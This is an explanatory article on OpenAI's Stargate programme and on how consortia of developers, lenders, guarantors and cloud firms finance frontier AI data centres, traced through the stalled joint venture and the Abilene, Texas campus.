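# Stargate and the consortia that pay for frontier AI compute

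## How a lab gets compute it cannot buy outright

Stargate is OpenAI's name for a group of very large data centres for training and running its AI models, which include those behind ChatGPT. The name became public in January 2025, when OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud and software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced a joint venture that was to spend $500 billion on such data centres over four years. By April 2026 the programme had seven sites in the United States with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, permits and company statements. The planned capacity is close to the peak electricity demand of New York City.

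Plans on this scale cost far more than the labs (the companies that train the most advanced models) earn, so most of the money has to come from other firms. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), OpenAI's rival Anthropic had annualised revenue below $9 billion when it announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. For Stargate, this raises the questions of what became of the $500 billion and whether money from several funders lets one lab carry out a larger training run than it could have paid for alone.

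### What a training run needs

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and a training run is the single long computation that sets them. The chips process a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the real text, correct every parameter slightly, then repeat with the next batch. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the same. xAI used computing power equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The computation used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

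A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers split it across many, and each chip must wait for the others' results before continuing. The connections between them usually need delays of no more than a few microseconds and speeds of hundreds of gigabits per second, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. The chips are therefore packed close together. A standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 of them and draws over 100 kilowatts.

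Labs also train several copies of a model at once on different parts of the data, and the copies must regularly exchange their corrections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example based on Meta's Llama model, in which each batch takes 6.2 seconds. If the exchange after each batch took 60 seconds and the chips sat idle during it, the run would take about ten times as long. Engineers can reduce the delay by exchanging less data or doing so less often.

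Distance between data centres makes training harder but doesn't prevent it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, but the distances are not public. *PowerScale* (2026) cites Microsoft's "AI superfactory", which spreads one model over linked sites, as the industry's example. In late 2025, Epoch AI guessed that single-site training would remain the norm for two years because individual campuses were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs, but it called this far from certain. Either way, the capacity of one campus or a few well-linked ones limits the size of a run. Compute that a lab rents elsewhere may be useful for serving customers or running experiments without making its largest run any larger.

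### The cluster and the run have different prices

A cluster of chips can still be used after a training run ends. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run cost about $40 million. The smaller figure is the amortised cost, which covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The paper assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips arrive, and charges the run only for the hours it used. Experiments and failed attempts raise the total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run.

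The amortised figure is more useful for judging whether a model earns back its cost. But a lab cannot start the run with $40 million of chips. It needs the whole cluster at once, so somebody must already have raised the $800 million. If the lab rents, the cluster's owner has to raise that money. An owner buying chips on this scale will want a customer for years, not for the few months of one run, and most of the financial engineering begins with that long lease.

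### Who does what on a campus

The developer finds the land, secures a power connection and permits, puts up the buildings and usually owns them. The chip owner buys the AI chips and the servers around them. A tenant signs a lease and owes the rent. The user is the lab whose models run on the chips. It may be the tenant or pay the tenant for access. Lenders supply most of the cash. A guarantor promises to cover a stated part of the loss if the tenant or borrower stops paying. The press often calls this promise a "backstop".

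Epoch AI describes Lake Mariner, one of the sites in Anthropic's buildout, as developed by TeraWulf, leased to the cloud company Fluidstack for an initial ten years, and used by Anthropic, which pays Fluidstack. Investors lent $3.2 billion for construction. Google guarantees part of the rent and received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in exchange. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows money to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic's sites and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a chip supplier that gains from each sale, is the guarantor for this arrangement.

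One firm can hold two or three of these roles, and outsiders often cannot tell who holds which. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because owners rent out so much computing remotely.

### A $10 billion campus on paper

A hypothetical campus costs $10 billion, including chips, and for simplicity one company owns all of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts servers and networks at about two thirds of such a cost, so roughly $6.8 billion would go on computing equipment and $3.2 billion on land, buildings and utility works.

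The developer sets up this project company solely to own the campus. Its shareholders put in $2 billion of equity, which buys ownership and does not have to be repaid. Lenders supply the other $8 billion as a project loan, secured by the campus, which the company repays from the campus's rent. Debt of 80% is normal in this kind of finance. The World Bank's *Finance Structures for PPP*, a guide to public-private infrastructure projects, gives a range of 70 to 95% for many of them. If the rent falls short, the lenders cannot pursue the shareholders for the difference, so the shareholders can lose no more than their $2 billion.

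The lenders agree to lend because of the lease. Suppose the tenant commits, before construction starts, to pay $1.6 billion a year for ten years. Each year the company pays $0.2 billion in running costs, then $1.1 billion to the lenders in interest and repayment, and the shareholders keep the remaining $0.3 billion, a return of 15%. If the rent drops by $0.3 billion, the shareholders get nothing that year, but the company can still pay the lenders in full.

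Suppose the tenant goes bankrupt soon after the campus opens, when the company still owes nearly all of the $8 billion. The lenders seize the campus and sell it. A guarantor has promised to cover up to $2 billion of any debt the sale doesn't repay.

| Sale price | Shareholders lose | Guarantor pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $1 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $7 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
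| $5 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

The World Bank describes equity as "first in, last out", meaning that shareholders' money goes in at the start and takes the first loss.

The sale price is the weak point. At the depreciation rate of Cottier and colleagues, the $6.8 billion of computing equipment would be worth about $4.9 billion after one year, while a year of payments would cut the loan by only about $0.6 billion. A campus whose AI tenant has failed may well also come up for sale when other AI tenants are in trouble.

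The guarantor pays nothing at the start and may never have to, but its promise lowers the interest rate lenders charge. Of the $34.5 billion in debt for Anthropic's chips, the largest block, $24 billion guaranteed by Broadcom, carries 5.75% interest. A $4.5 billion block without the guarantee carries 8.5%. Epoch AI treats the gap of 2.75 percentage points as an upper bound on the guarantee's value to investors, because the guaranteed debt is also "senior", meaning it is repaid before the "junior" debt in the other block.

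Guarantees have conditions as well as limits. Google's support at Lake Mariner takes effect only as each lease begins, and until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Even with Google as guarantor, the interest rate on their loan is 7.75%.

### One shared company, or a chain of contracts

One firm or several can own the project company. If several do, it is a joint venture, and the partners share its profits and losses according to their stakes. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, from the law firm White & Case, describes a common version in which a large cloud company takes a minority stake in a holding company, a private lender takes the majority, and the holding company owns the project company outright. The cloud company then typically rents the capacity on a long lease and may add guarantees of its own. Most of the debt stays off the cloud company's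 balance sheet, which the Bank for International Settlements calls "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

In a chain of contracts, separate companies supply the compute without forming a joint one. One owns the buildings, another rents them and fills them with its own chips, and the lab pays the chip owner for computing. Each may have its own lenders, and no company has a claim on another's profits. What each loses in a failure depends on the terms of its own contracts. If the lab stops paying, the chip owner still owes the building owner rent.

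Both arrangements can create a consortium, meaning two or more independent firms that each risk capital on compute for AI labs. The spending is easier to count in a joint venture, which has one set of accounts, than in a chain, where several firms announce the same campus. The invented campus could appear in the news as a $10 billion project, an $8 billion loan, a $16 billion lease and a $2 billion guarantee, which add up to $36 billion even though the campus cost $10 billion.

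### Five stages of an announced sum

It helps to ask how far any given sum or capacity has got:

1. Announced: a firm has named the figure in public. This binds nobody.
2. Contracted: the parties have signed leases or purchase orders, and walking away would cost them something.
3. Financed: shareholders and lenders have committed the money.
4. Built: the buildings stand, with power and cooling in place.
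5. Operating: the chips are in and the lab can run its work on them.

Even committed money is mostly unspent at first. The lenders financing Anthropic's chips release their $34.5 billion in about 16 steps as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have released around $24 billion by summer 2027.

A data center building can take months to start operating after it is built. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, the third and fourth of eight buildings looked complete from above in March 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates their operation to late May. "Delivered" can also refer to different stages. When a developer delivers a building, the tenant may receive a finished shell with no chips in it. When Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight Abilene buildings to its customer, Epoch AI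 took this to mean that the chips were installed and ready for use. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, and Epoch AI extrapolated its estimate of 1 November from the pace of the earlier ones.

### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Firms usually state the size of a campus as electric power, measured as either IT power or facility power. IT power is the maximum supply for the computing equipment alone, while facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and lighting. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site. Abilene has 824 megawatts of IT power and nearly 1,200 megawatts of facility power, at 147 megawatts for each of its eight buildings. Articles can therefore correctly give its size as either 0.8 or 1.2 gigawatts.

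The price per gigawatt also depends on whether the gigawatts are IT power or facility power. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Both measures describe capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is usually 60 to 80% of it.

Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI therefore converts all chips into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most frontier training runs use, by that of one Nvidia H100, about 2,000 trillion operations per second. Abilene comes to about 1.0 million H100-equivalents on 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. For the planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which is to open with later chips, Epoch AI projects 4.2 million on 2 gigawatts, or two and a half times as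 much computing per gigawatt. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two campuses with the same count may not be able to handle the same training run.

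## The joint venture announced in January 2025

The name Stargate first appeared in the press in March 2024, when it referred to a single supercomputer. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data centre project that could cost up to $100 billion, that the supercomputer would start work in 2028, and that Microsoft would probably pay. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) describes Stargate as the last of five phases of supercomputers. The companies were then midway through the third phase, and Microsoft was working on a smaller machine for the fourth, planned for about 2026. The $100 billion figure was tentative and came from two people, one who had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and another who had seen some of Microsoft's early estimates.

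The $100 billion plan would have strained even Microsoft's finances. Kahn (2024), in *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?*, put the sum at more than three times the company's capital spending in 2023 and twice its pace for 2024. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of neural networks, called it "the second worst AI investment in history", behind self-driving cars. Kahn pointed out that many investors had shared the cost of self-driving cars, whereas Microsoft would pay for Stargate alone. The investment was odder still because Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most mental work. Microsoft would have had no right to sell any AGI that the machine produced.

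Ten months later the name came back with four funders and five times the sum.

### What the partners announced

On 21 January 2025 Altman announced Stargate at the White House with President Donald Trump, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son and Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison. The joint statement, published by SoftBank as *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), describes "a new company which intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. The statement lists Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm only as technology partners, not as funders.

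The announcement commits the firms to very little. The company "intends" to invest, and the partners were still looking at sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", so they had not finished the binding contracts among themselves. The whole $500 billion was therefore only an announced sum. The announcement also gives no capacity in gigawatts. The 10-gigawatt target appears in later accounts, such as Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*.

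The partners planned the new Stargate as a series of campuses across the country, not a bigger version of the 2024 machine, so five times the money did not mean a supercomputer five times as large. The size and cost of the biggest campus matter more for OpenAI's largest training run than the total does, but the announcement gave neither.

Parts of the plan predated the announcement. Ellison told the White House audience that ten data centres of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Texas (Gerut, 2025, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*). Son had also promised Trump to invest $100 billion in American firms over four years. SoftBank's role in Stargate was part of that promise, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?*

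OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to join, because Microsoft had been its exclusive supplier of data centre capacity since 2019. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft (2025) replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity, so Microsoft could choose to supply any additional computing OpenAI wanted before OpenAI went elsewhere. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". As part of the same agreement, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

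Microsoft gave up the right in October 2025, after nine months, and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025).

### Who was to put in what

The day after the White House event, Altman told some colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, The Information reported. OpenAI would effectively hold 40% of the venture, which would act as a kind of extension of OpenAI. SoftBank would also hold 40%, though this is an inference from his remarks. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19bn to Stargate AI data center*.

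Accounts differ on the other two funders. Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information, has Oracle and MGX investing a combined $7 billion, but others have them putting in $7 billion each. The totals follow directly:

| | $7 billion together | $7 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| Total equity | $45 billion | $52 billion |
| Share bought by $19 billion | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Oracle's and MGX's combined share | 15.6% | 26.9% |
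| Left to find of the first $100 billion | $55 billion | $48 billion |

If $19 billion bought exactly 40%, total equity would be $47.5 billion, so the $45 billion total is $2.5 billion too low and the $52 billion total is $4.5 billion too high. More importantly, new shareholders could close the first gap by adding $2.5 billion, which would bring OpenAI and SoftBank down to exactly 40% each. With $52 billion, their stakes would already be below 40%, and new shareholders could only reduce them further. The $7 billion is therefore more likely a combined figure, but this isn't certain because partners can agree on stakes that don't match the cash they put in.

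Most of the remaining $55 billion was to be debt, and Axios reported that SoftBank was responsible for raising it. The next $400 billion would come from existing investors, new investors and lenders.

It was unclear where the two lead partners would find even their $19 billion. OpenAI had raised only about $20 billion in its history, according to Data Center Dynamics, and some of that was credit for cloud services. It was thought to be losing money, so it would probably have to sell shares or borrow. Son was planning to put a total of about $40 billion into Stargate and OpenAI, The Information reported, and SoftBank had begun talks to borrow up to $18.5 billion against its listed holdings.

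Subtracting the $19 billion for the joint venture from Son's $40 billion leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI itself, slightly more than the $19 billion OpenAI needed for its own stake. If OpenAI had used that money to fund its stake, SoftBank would have supplied $38 billion of the $45 billion. This is conjecture, but it shows how a consortium that lists four funders can have fewer independent sources of money.

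### Equity of 10%

Within three weeks the partners were discussing a structure with far more debt. *SoftBank weighs debt-heavy financing in US$500b AI push* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia, describes SoftBank's interest in project loans like those that pay for pipelines and power plants. In one scenario the four funders would supply about 10% of the cost as equity and borrow much of the rest. The Wall Street Journal also reported an equity share as low as 10%.

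These reports seem to conflict with the $45 billion, which is 45% of the first $100 billion but only 9% of the full $500 billion. Bloomberg calculated that a 10% share of the full programme would be about $50 billion, with SoftBank and OpenAI each contributing between $15 billion and a little under $25 billion. The $19 billion falls inside that range. The two sets of reports may therefore describe the same money. Many readers in January took it as a large down payment on the first phase, but it might have had to cover all four years. Sharon Chen, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that with 10% equity SoftBank might need less than $5 billion for the first $100 billion of spending.

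One possible breakdown had 10% in ordinary shares, 20% in a middle layer and 70% in senior debt. The middle layer would combine preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders, with mezzanine debt, which is repaid after senior debt. On $100 billion of data centres, a $25 billion loss would wipe out the $10 billion of ordinary shares and take $15 billion from the middle layer, while the senior lenders would lose nothing. Another version had a middle layer of 40% and senior debt of 50%.

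Lenders accept this much leverage for pipelines and bridges because they can forecast the income, which they could not do for Stargate. Bloomberg described the cash from AI services as hypothetical and knew of few, if any, data centre projects with so much debt. The partners had not yet made any decisions, but they expected to finance much of the programme project by project, with different investors in each.

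The Financial Times reported that the data centres would serve only OpenAI. The loss-making company was also to own 40% of the venture, so the lenders would have depended on it for both rent and capital. If OpenAI ran into trouble, the rent would stop and one of the venture's two largest shareholders would have no money to put in at the same time.

### Musk's challenge

Elon Musk, who ran the rival lab xAI and held a White House post at the time, dismissed the announcement almost at once. He wrote that the partners "don't actually have the money", as quoted in Wccftech's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim*. Altman denied it. Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, called the financial backing "quite solid". Neither Haas nor Musk was neutral, since SoftBank controls Arm and Musk was leading an unsolicited bid for OpenAI by early February.

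If Musk meant that the partners had not lined up the $100 billion in January 2025, the evidence supports him. Three weeks later, according to the Bloomberg report, SoftBank had yet to settle where the money for much of Stargate would come from. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote of a "structured, phased approach to investment" and said that the companies were engaging institutional investors, which suggests that they did not already have the cash.

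This charge is weaker than it sounds, because nobody collects $500 billion before building starts. A fairer test is whether the money came when the venture needed it. It did not, as the rest of 2025 would show, though OpenAI's data centres in general largely did get funding when they needed it, through contracts that the partners and others signed outside the joint venture. Altman was right that construction was going ahead, but other firms owned the buildings in Texas, so they did not prove that the new company had funds.

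### A year without a data centre

SoftBank's financing talks had run into trouble by May 2025, amid uncertainty over American tariffs, according to a Bloomberg report that Siegler quotes. TechRadar's *Open AI's massive Project Stargate is already struggling, may be scaled back* reports that Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said around the middle of the year that Stargate had not yet been formed. Catz led one of the four funders, so her statement is better evidence than most of the reporting on the venture, which relies on unnamed sources.

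In July, *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off* (Brown and Jin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, said that the "newly formed company" had yet to complete a single data centre deal. Whether the company had been formed depends on what counts as forming it. The partners had registered a Stargate LLC in Delaware, which takes little more than a form and a fee. A working joint venture also needs an agreement on who pays, who decides and who owns what, and Catz may have meant that the partners had no such agreement.

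The Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over crucial terms, including where to build and how many of the data centres to put on sites linked to SB Energy, an energy developer that SoftBank owns. SoftBank also held the trademark to the Stargate name, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*. By then the partners, who had promised in January to start spending $100 billion immediately, had cut their plans for the year to one small data centre, probably in Ohio.

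Meanwhile, OpenAI was finding capacity elsewhere and needed the joint venture less and less. In the same week as the Journal's report, it announced that it would develop a further 4.5 gigawatts with Oracle. Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025) reported that SoftBank was not financing any of this, but that OpenAI still called it part of Stargate and said that with this deal it expected to exceed the $500 billion. In January, one new company was supposed to invest that sum, but OpenAI was now counting a contract with Oracle towards it. The Decoder, a German news site, estimated that OpenAI's agreements with Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave gave it nearly as much computing power as Stargate was supposed to deliver that year.

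In August, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank had conceded the project needed more time. A month later, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites. The text SoftBank published described Stargate as OpenAI's general platform for AI infrastructure and no longer as the "new company" announced in January.

The fullest account of what went wrong came in February 2026, again from The Information. The joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to three people involved in what the article called a "shelved idea". The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* notes that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment. Many outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it. It is more credible because it fits Catz's remark and the Journal's findings from seven months earlier.

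According to the most detailed summary, Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference, OpenAI's $500 billion "Stargate" plan remains stalled* (2026), the three companies disagreed within weeks of the White House event about who was responsible for what, and nobody took the lead. Some executives proposed making Stargate an independent company that would build the data centres and lease them to OpenAI, perhaps with some OpenAI employees on its staff. They also discussed using it to raise capital for chips, but neither idea was carried out.

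### OpenAI tries to borrow alone

While the partners argued, OpenAI looked into building data centers on its own. Its employees travelled around the country searching for sites for campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, preferring places that could supply ample power in 2026 and 2027. If those figures are facility power, then at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, one campus would cost $24 billion to $36 billion including chips, more than OpenAI had raised in total by January 2025.

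According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the lenders were unwilling to put billions of dollars behind a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Financial News (2026), a Korean newspaper, also reports that they doubted OpenAI could repay its debts. Wallstreetcn reports a refusal too, but adds that when OpenAI's executives worked out the costs, they realised that the financing would be expensive, and that it would be much cheaper if a tenant with better credit, such as Oracle, signed the lease and sublet the capacity to OpenAI.

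A very high interest rate can have much the same effect as a refusal to lend, because at some rate a campus stops paying for itself. In the invented example of a $10 billion campus with an $8 billion loan, shareholders kept $300 million a year. The interest rates on the safer and riskier blocks of debt for Anthropic's chips differed by 2.75 percentage points. Adding that difference to the rate on the $8 billion loan would cost $220 million a year and leave shareholders with $80 million, a 4% return on their $2 billion.

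This also suggests why a jointly owned company might not have solved the problem. Its equity would have given the lenders a cushion, but beyond that they would still have depended on OpenAI's credit, unless SoftBank or Oracle had also guaranteed the rent. When Oracle signs the lease, it owes the rent itself, which may be worth more to a lender than Oracle's share of $7 billion in equity.

In the spring, OpenAI's Stargate team met Oracle executives, including Clay Magouyrk, who then ran Oracle's cloud business. They settled on one large agreement for the 4.5 gigawatts, which let the companies spread their risk over several campuses instead of negotiating each one separately. Within about two months, OpenAI had paused its own building plans, and Oracle took some of the sites OpenAI had considered, including one in Wisconsin that belonged to the developer Vantage Data Centers.

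The episode bears directly on whether other firms' money buys a lab more compute than it could get alone. In early 2025, if the report is right, OpenAI could not finance even one campus of about a gigawatt on terms it would accept, but with Oracle's signature it could have several. Oracle's credit made the difference, and Oracle could supply it without a joint venture.

The delays were expensive for OpenAI. It had aimed to secure commitments by the end of 2025, through SoftBank and Oracle, for 10 gigawatts over the next three years, but it fell short. To cover its needs, it signed deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and with the chip companies AMD and Cerebras. According to Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's gross margin for 2025, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its services, was lower than expected because it had to buy expensive computing at the last minute. OpenAI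 also raised its forecast for compute spending before 2030 from $450 billion to $665 billion, though Wallstreetcn doesn't say how much of the increase came from the delays.

### The quarrel over control

OpenAI still hoped to own a data centre at one site, in Milam County, Texas. It had planned a campus of about a gigawatt there but shelved the plans during the talks with Oracle. Construction stopped, and OpenAI lost its general contractor because of the delay. After the Oracle deal, OpenAI returned to the site with SoftBank as its partner. The two disagreed over ownership, because OpenAI wanted the campus to be its first self-built data centre, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it.

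In September and October 2025, OpenAI's team flew to Japan several times to settle the matter with Son. Under the compromise, SB Energy develops and owns the campus. OpenAI signed a long lease and controls the design, including the layout of the computing cluster, the cooling and the power equipment. The companies broke ground in October.

The January announcement set up this conflict because it gave SoftBank financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility but left open who would own the buildings. Each had good reason to want them. An owner that borrows for a campus needs the building as security for its lenders, and it keeps the building's remaining value when the lease ends. A lab needs the design to suit the next generation of chips and its own training runs. A lease with design rights gives each party most of what it needs, which may be why OpenAI hoped to use the Milam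 County agreement as a template for others. But it makes the two companies landlord and tenant, with no shared venture.

OpenAI and SoftBank did put equity into one company together. CNA's *OpenAI, SoftBank invest $1 billion in SB Energy as Stargate buildout expands* reports that they invested $500 million each in SB Energy in January 2026. The plan reported a year earlier had them putting a combined $38 billion into the joint venture.

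Friar presented OpenAI's retreat from owning data centres as a choice. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, she said the company was relying on its partners to "keep the balance sheet light" and left open where it would be in three years. That may have been a fair description of the policy by then, but OpenAI had adopted it only after trying to borrow for its own campuses. Two employees told The Information that the company still meant to build its own data centres one day.

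### What became of Stargate LLC

By April 2026 the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had recast the joint venture. Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026), a Brazilian account of that report, describes Stargate as a kind of umbrella brand for OpenAI's infrastructure deals. One of the Financial Times's sources no longer knew what the name meant. OpenAI maintains that it is ahead of its original schedule, with more than 8 gigawatts secured, but that capacity comes from its separate contracts.

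There is no known SoftBank or Oracle filing that records capital paid into Stargate LLC, and no known notice that the partners have dissolved it. Small payments could easily have gone unnoticed, because Delaware does not require such companies to publish accounts or name their owners. But SoftBank is a listed company and would have had to show a contribution anywhere near $19 billion in its own accounts. Most likely, the funders never paid in the reported equity, and Stargate LLC, if it still exists, is a registered company with few or no assets.

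## Abilene, Texas, the first campus to operate

While Stargate LLC developed nothing, a campus for OpenAI was going up outside Abilene, in west Texas, on land where developers had first planned to mine cryptocurrency. Crusoe builds and operates the campus. It owns the buildings with two investment firms through a joint venture that is separate from Stargate LLC, and banks led by JPMorgan Chase lent most of the money for the buildings. Oracle rents them and fills them with chips it owns, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing.

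### Who paid for the buildings

The project is older than the Stargate announcement. Epoch AI dates the clearing of land for the first two buildings to the end of May 2024. That October, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment fund manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data centre adviser and investor, to pay for two buildings with a combined 206 megawatts. A "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant", meaning a very large cloud company, had already leased all of the space. *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (Coen, 2025) reports that Bloomberg later identified the tenant as Oracle.

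Crusoe called the deal a "fully funded forward takeout", which roughly means that investors commit to a building before it exists, so the developer can keep most of its own capital for the next project.

JPMorgan lent the venture $2.3 billion in January 2025. Coen reported the loan in the week of the White House event, and *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, is also from January, though some accounts date the loan to May. In May the partners agreed to add six buildings, and a group of lenders led by JPMorgan provided a second, larger loan of $7.1 billion, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025), a secondary source, names Bank of America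 as another lender and adds that a dedicated property company owns the buildings.

Crusoe (2025) described the enlarged venture as worth $15 billion. Press reports sometimes attach that sum to the six new buildings alone. But Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing* puts the debt and equity for the second phase at $11.6 billion, and adding the original $3.4 billion gives exactly $15 billion. The larger sum therefore covers all eight buildings. If the two loans were the only debt, the money divides like this:

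| | Total | Loan | Equity | Debt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | $3.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.1 billion | 68% |
| Next six buildings | $11.6 billion | $7.1 billion | $4.5 billion | 61% |
| All eight | $15.0 billion | $9.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 63% |

Sacra, which researches private companies, gives similar figures of $9.6 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity. Crusoe expected revenue of only about $500 million in 2025, so most of the equity probably came from Blue Owl's funds.

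The owners paid more than a third of the cost themselves, even though a large company had committed to paying the rent. The 10% equity that the Stargate partners were discussing in February 2025 therefore looks optimistic. The comparison isn't exact, because these are construction loans, and owners can often borrow more once a building is finished and earning rent.

### Who paid for the chips

Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to a Financial Times report summarised in DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*. The same report had Oracle spending around $40 billion on about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and renting their computing power to OpenAI. The number of chips fits Crusoe's plan for up to 50,000 in each building. (Crusoe actually wrote 50,000 "NVL72s", but those are Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets, and so many would draw over 5,000 megawatts.)

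The reported costs of $40 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings add up to $55 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole campus cost $31.2 billion. If two thirds of that went to computing equipment, as is usual in Epoch AI's estimates, the equipment cost about $21 billion and everything else about $10 billion, both well below the reported sums.

The $15 billion figure is better evidence for the cost of the buildings, because the owners announced it and most of it matches known loans. Epoch AI's total is close to what its standard cost per gigawatt would give for any campus of this size. The chip figure is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources. It works out to $100,000 per chip, compared with about $53,000 in Epoch AI's estimate, and may include networks or other equipment. A reasonable range for the cost of the whole campus is $36 billion to $55 billion.

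Oracle pays for chips with its own cash, money raised by borrowing and selling shares, and customer prepayments. In the quarter that ended in August 2026, its capital spending across all its sites was $28.45 billion, but customer prepayments cut its own outlay to $17.97 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

| Party | What it put in | What it owns | What it is paid from |
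|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | Construction work and some equity | Part of the property venture | Its share of the rent, and its work as builder and operator |
| Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital | Most of the equity | The rest of the property venture | Rent left over after loan payments |
| JPMorgan and other lenders | $9.4 billion in loans | A claim on the property until the venture repays them | Rent, or a new loan that replaces theirs |
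| Oracle | The chips and a promise of 15 years' rent | The chips, and the right to use the buildings | OpenAI's payments for computing |
| OpenAI | A promise to pay Oracle | Nothing on the campus, as far as is known | Its customers and investors |

Oracle has the most exposed position in this chain. It owes rent for 15 years, but its chips would lose four fifths of their value in five years at the 28% annual depreciation that Cottier and colleagues assume. Clay Magouyrk, now one of Oracle's two chief executives, disputes that chips age so quickly. He told investors in September 2026 that when contracts for older chips expired that quarter, Oracle renewed or resold the capacity for 20% more. Most of those chips, he said, were at least four years old. That is real evidence against steep depreciation, but chips were scarce at the time. Oracle might not get such prices if one customer returned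 400,000 chips at once.

The city granted the project a tax abatement. Oracle's representatives say Abilene will still collect about $30 million a year and gain 1,000 long-term jobs (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). According to the Texas Tribune, the campus needs about 100 people to run it. Rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%.

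### What the Stargate announcement added

By 21 January 2025 the first two buildings had a site, a tenant and committed investors, and had been under construction for more than seven months. Their bank loan closed that month. The Financial Times reported that Stargate itself had no financial role in the campus, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega facility*. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) calls SoftBank an investment partner in the campus, but Crusoe did not name SoftBank among the owners.

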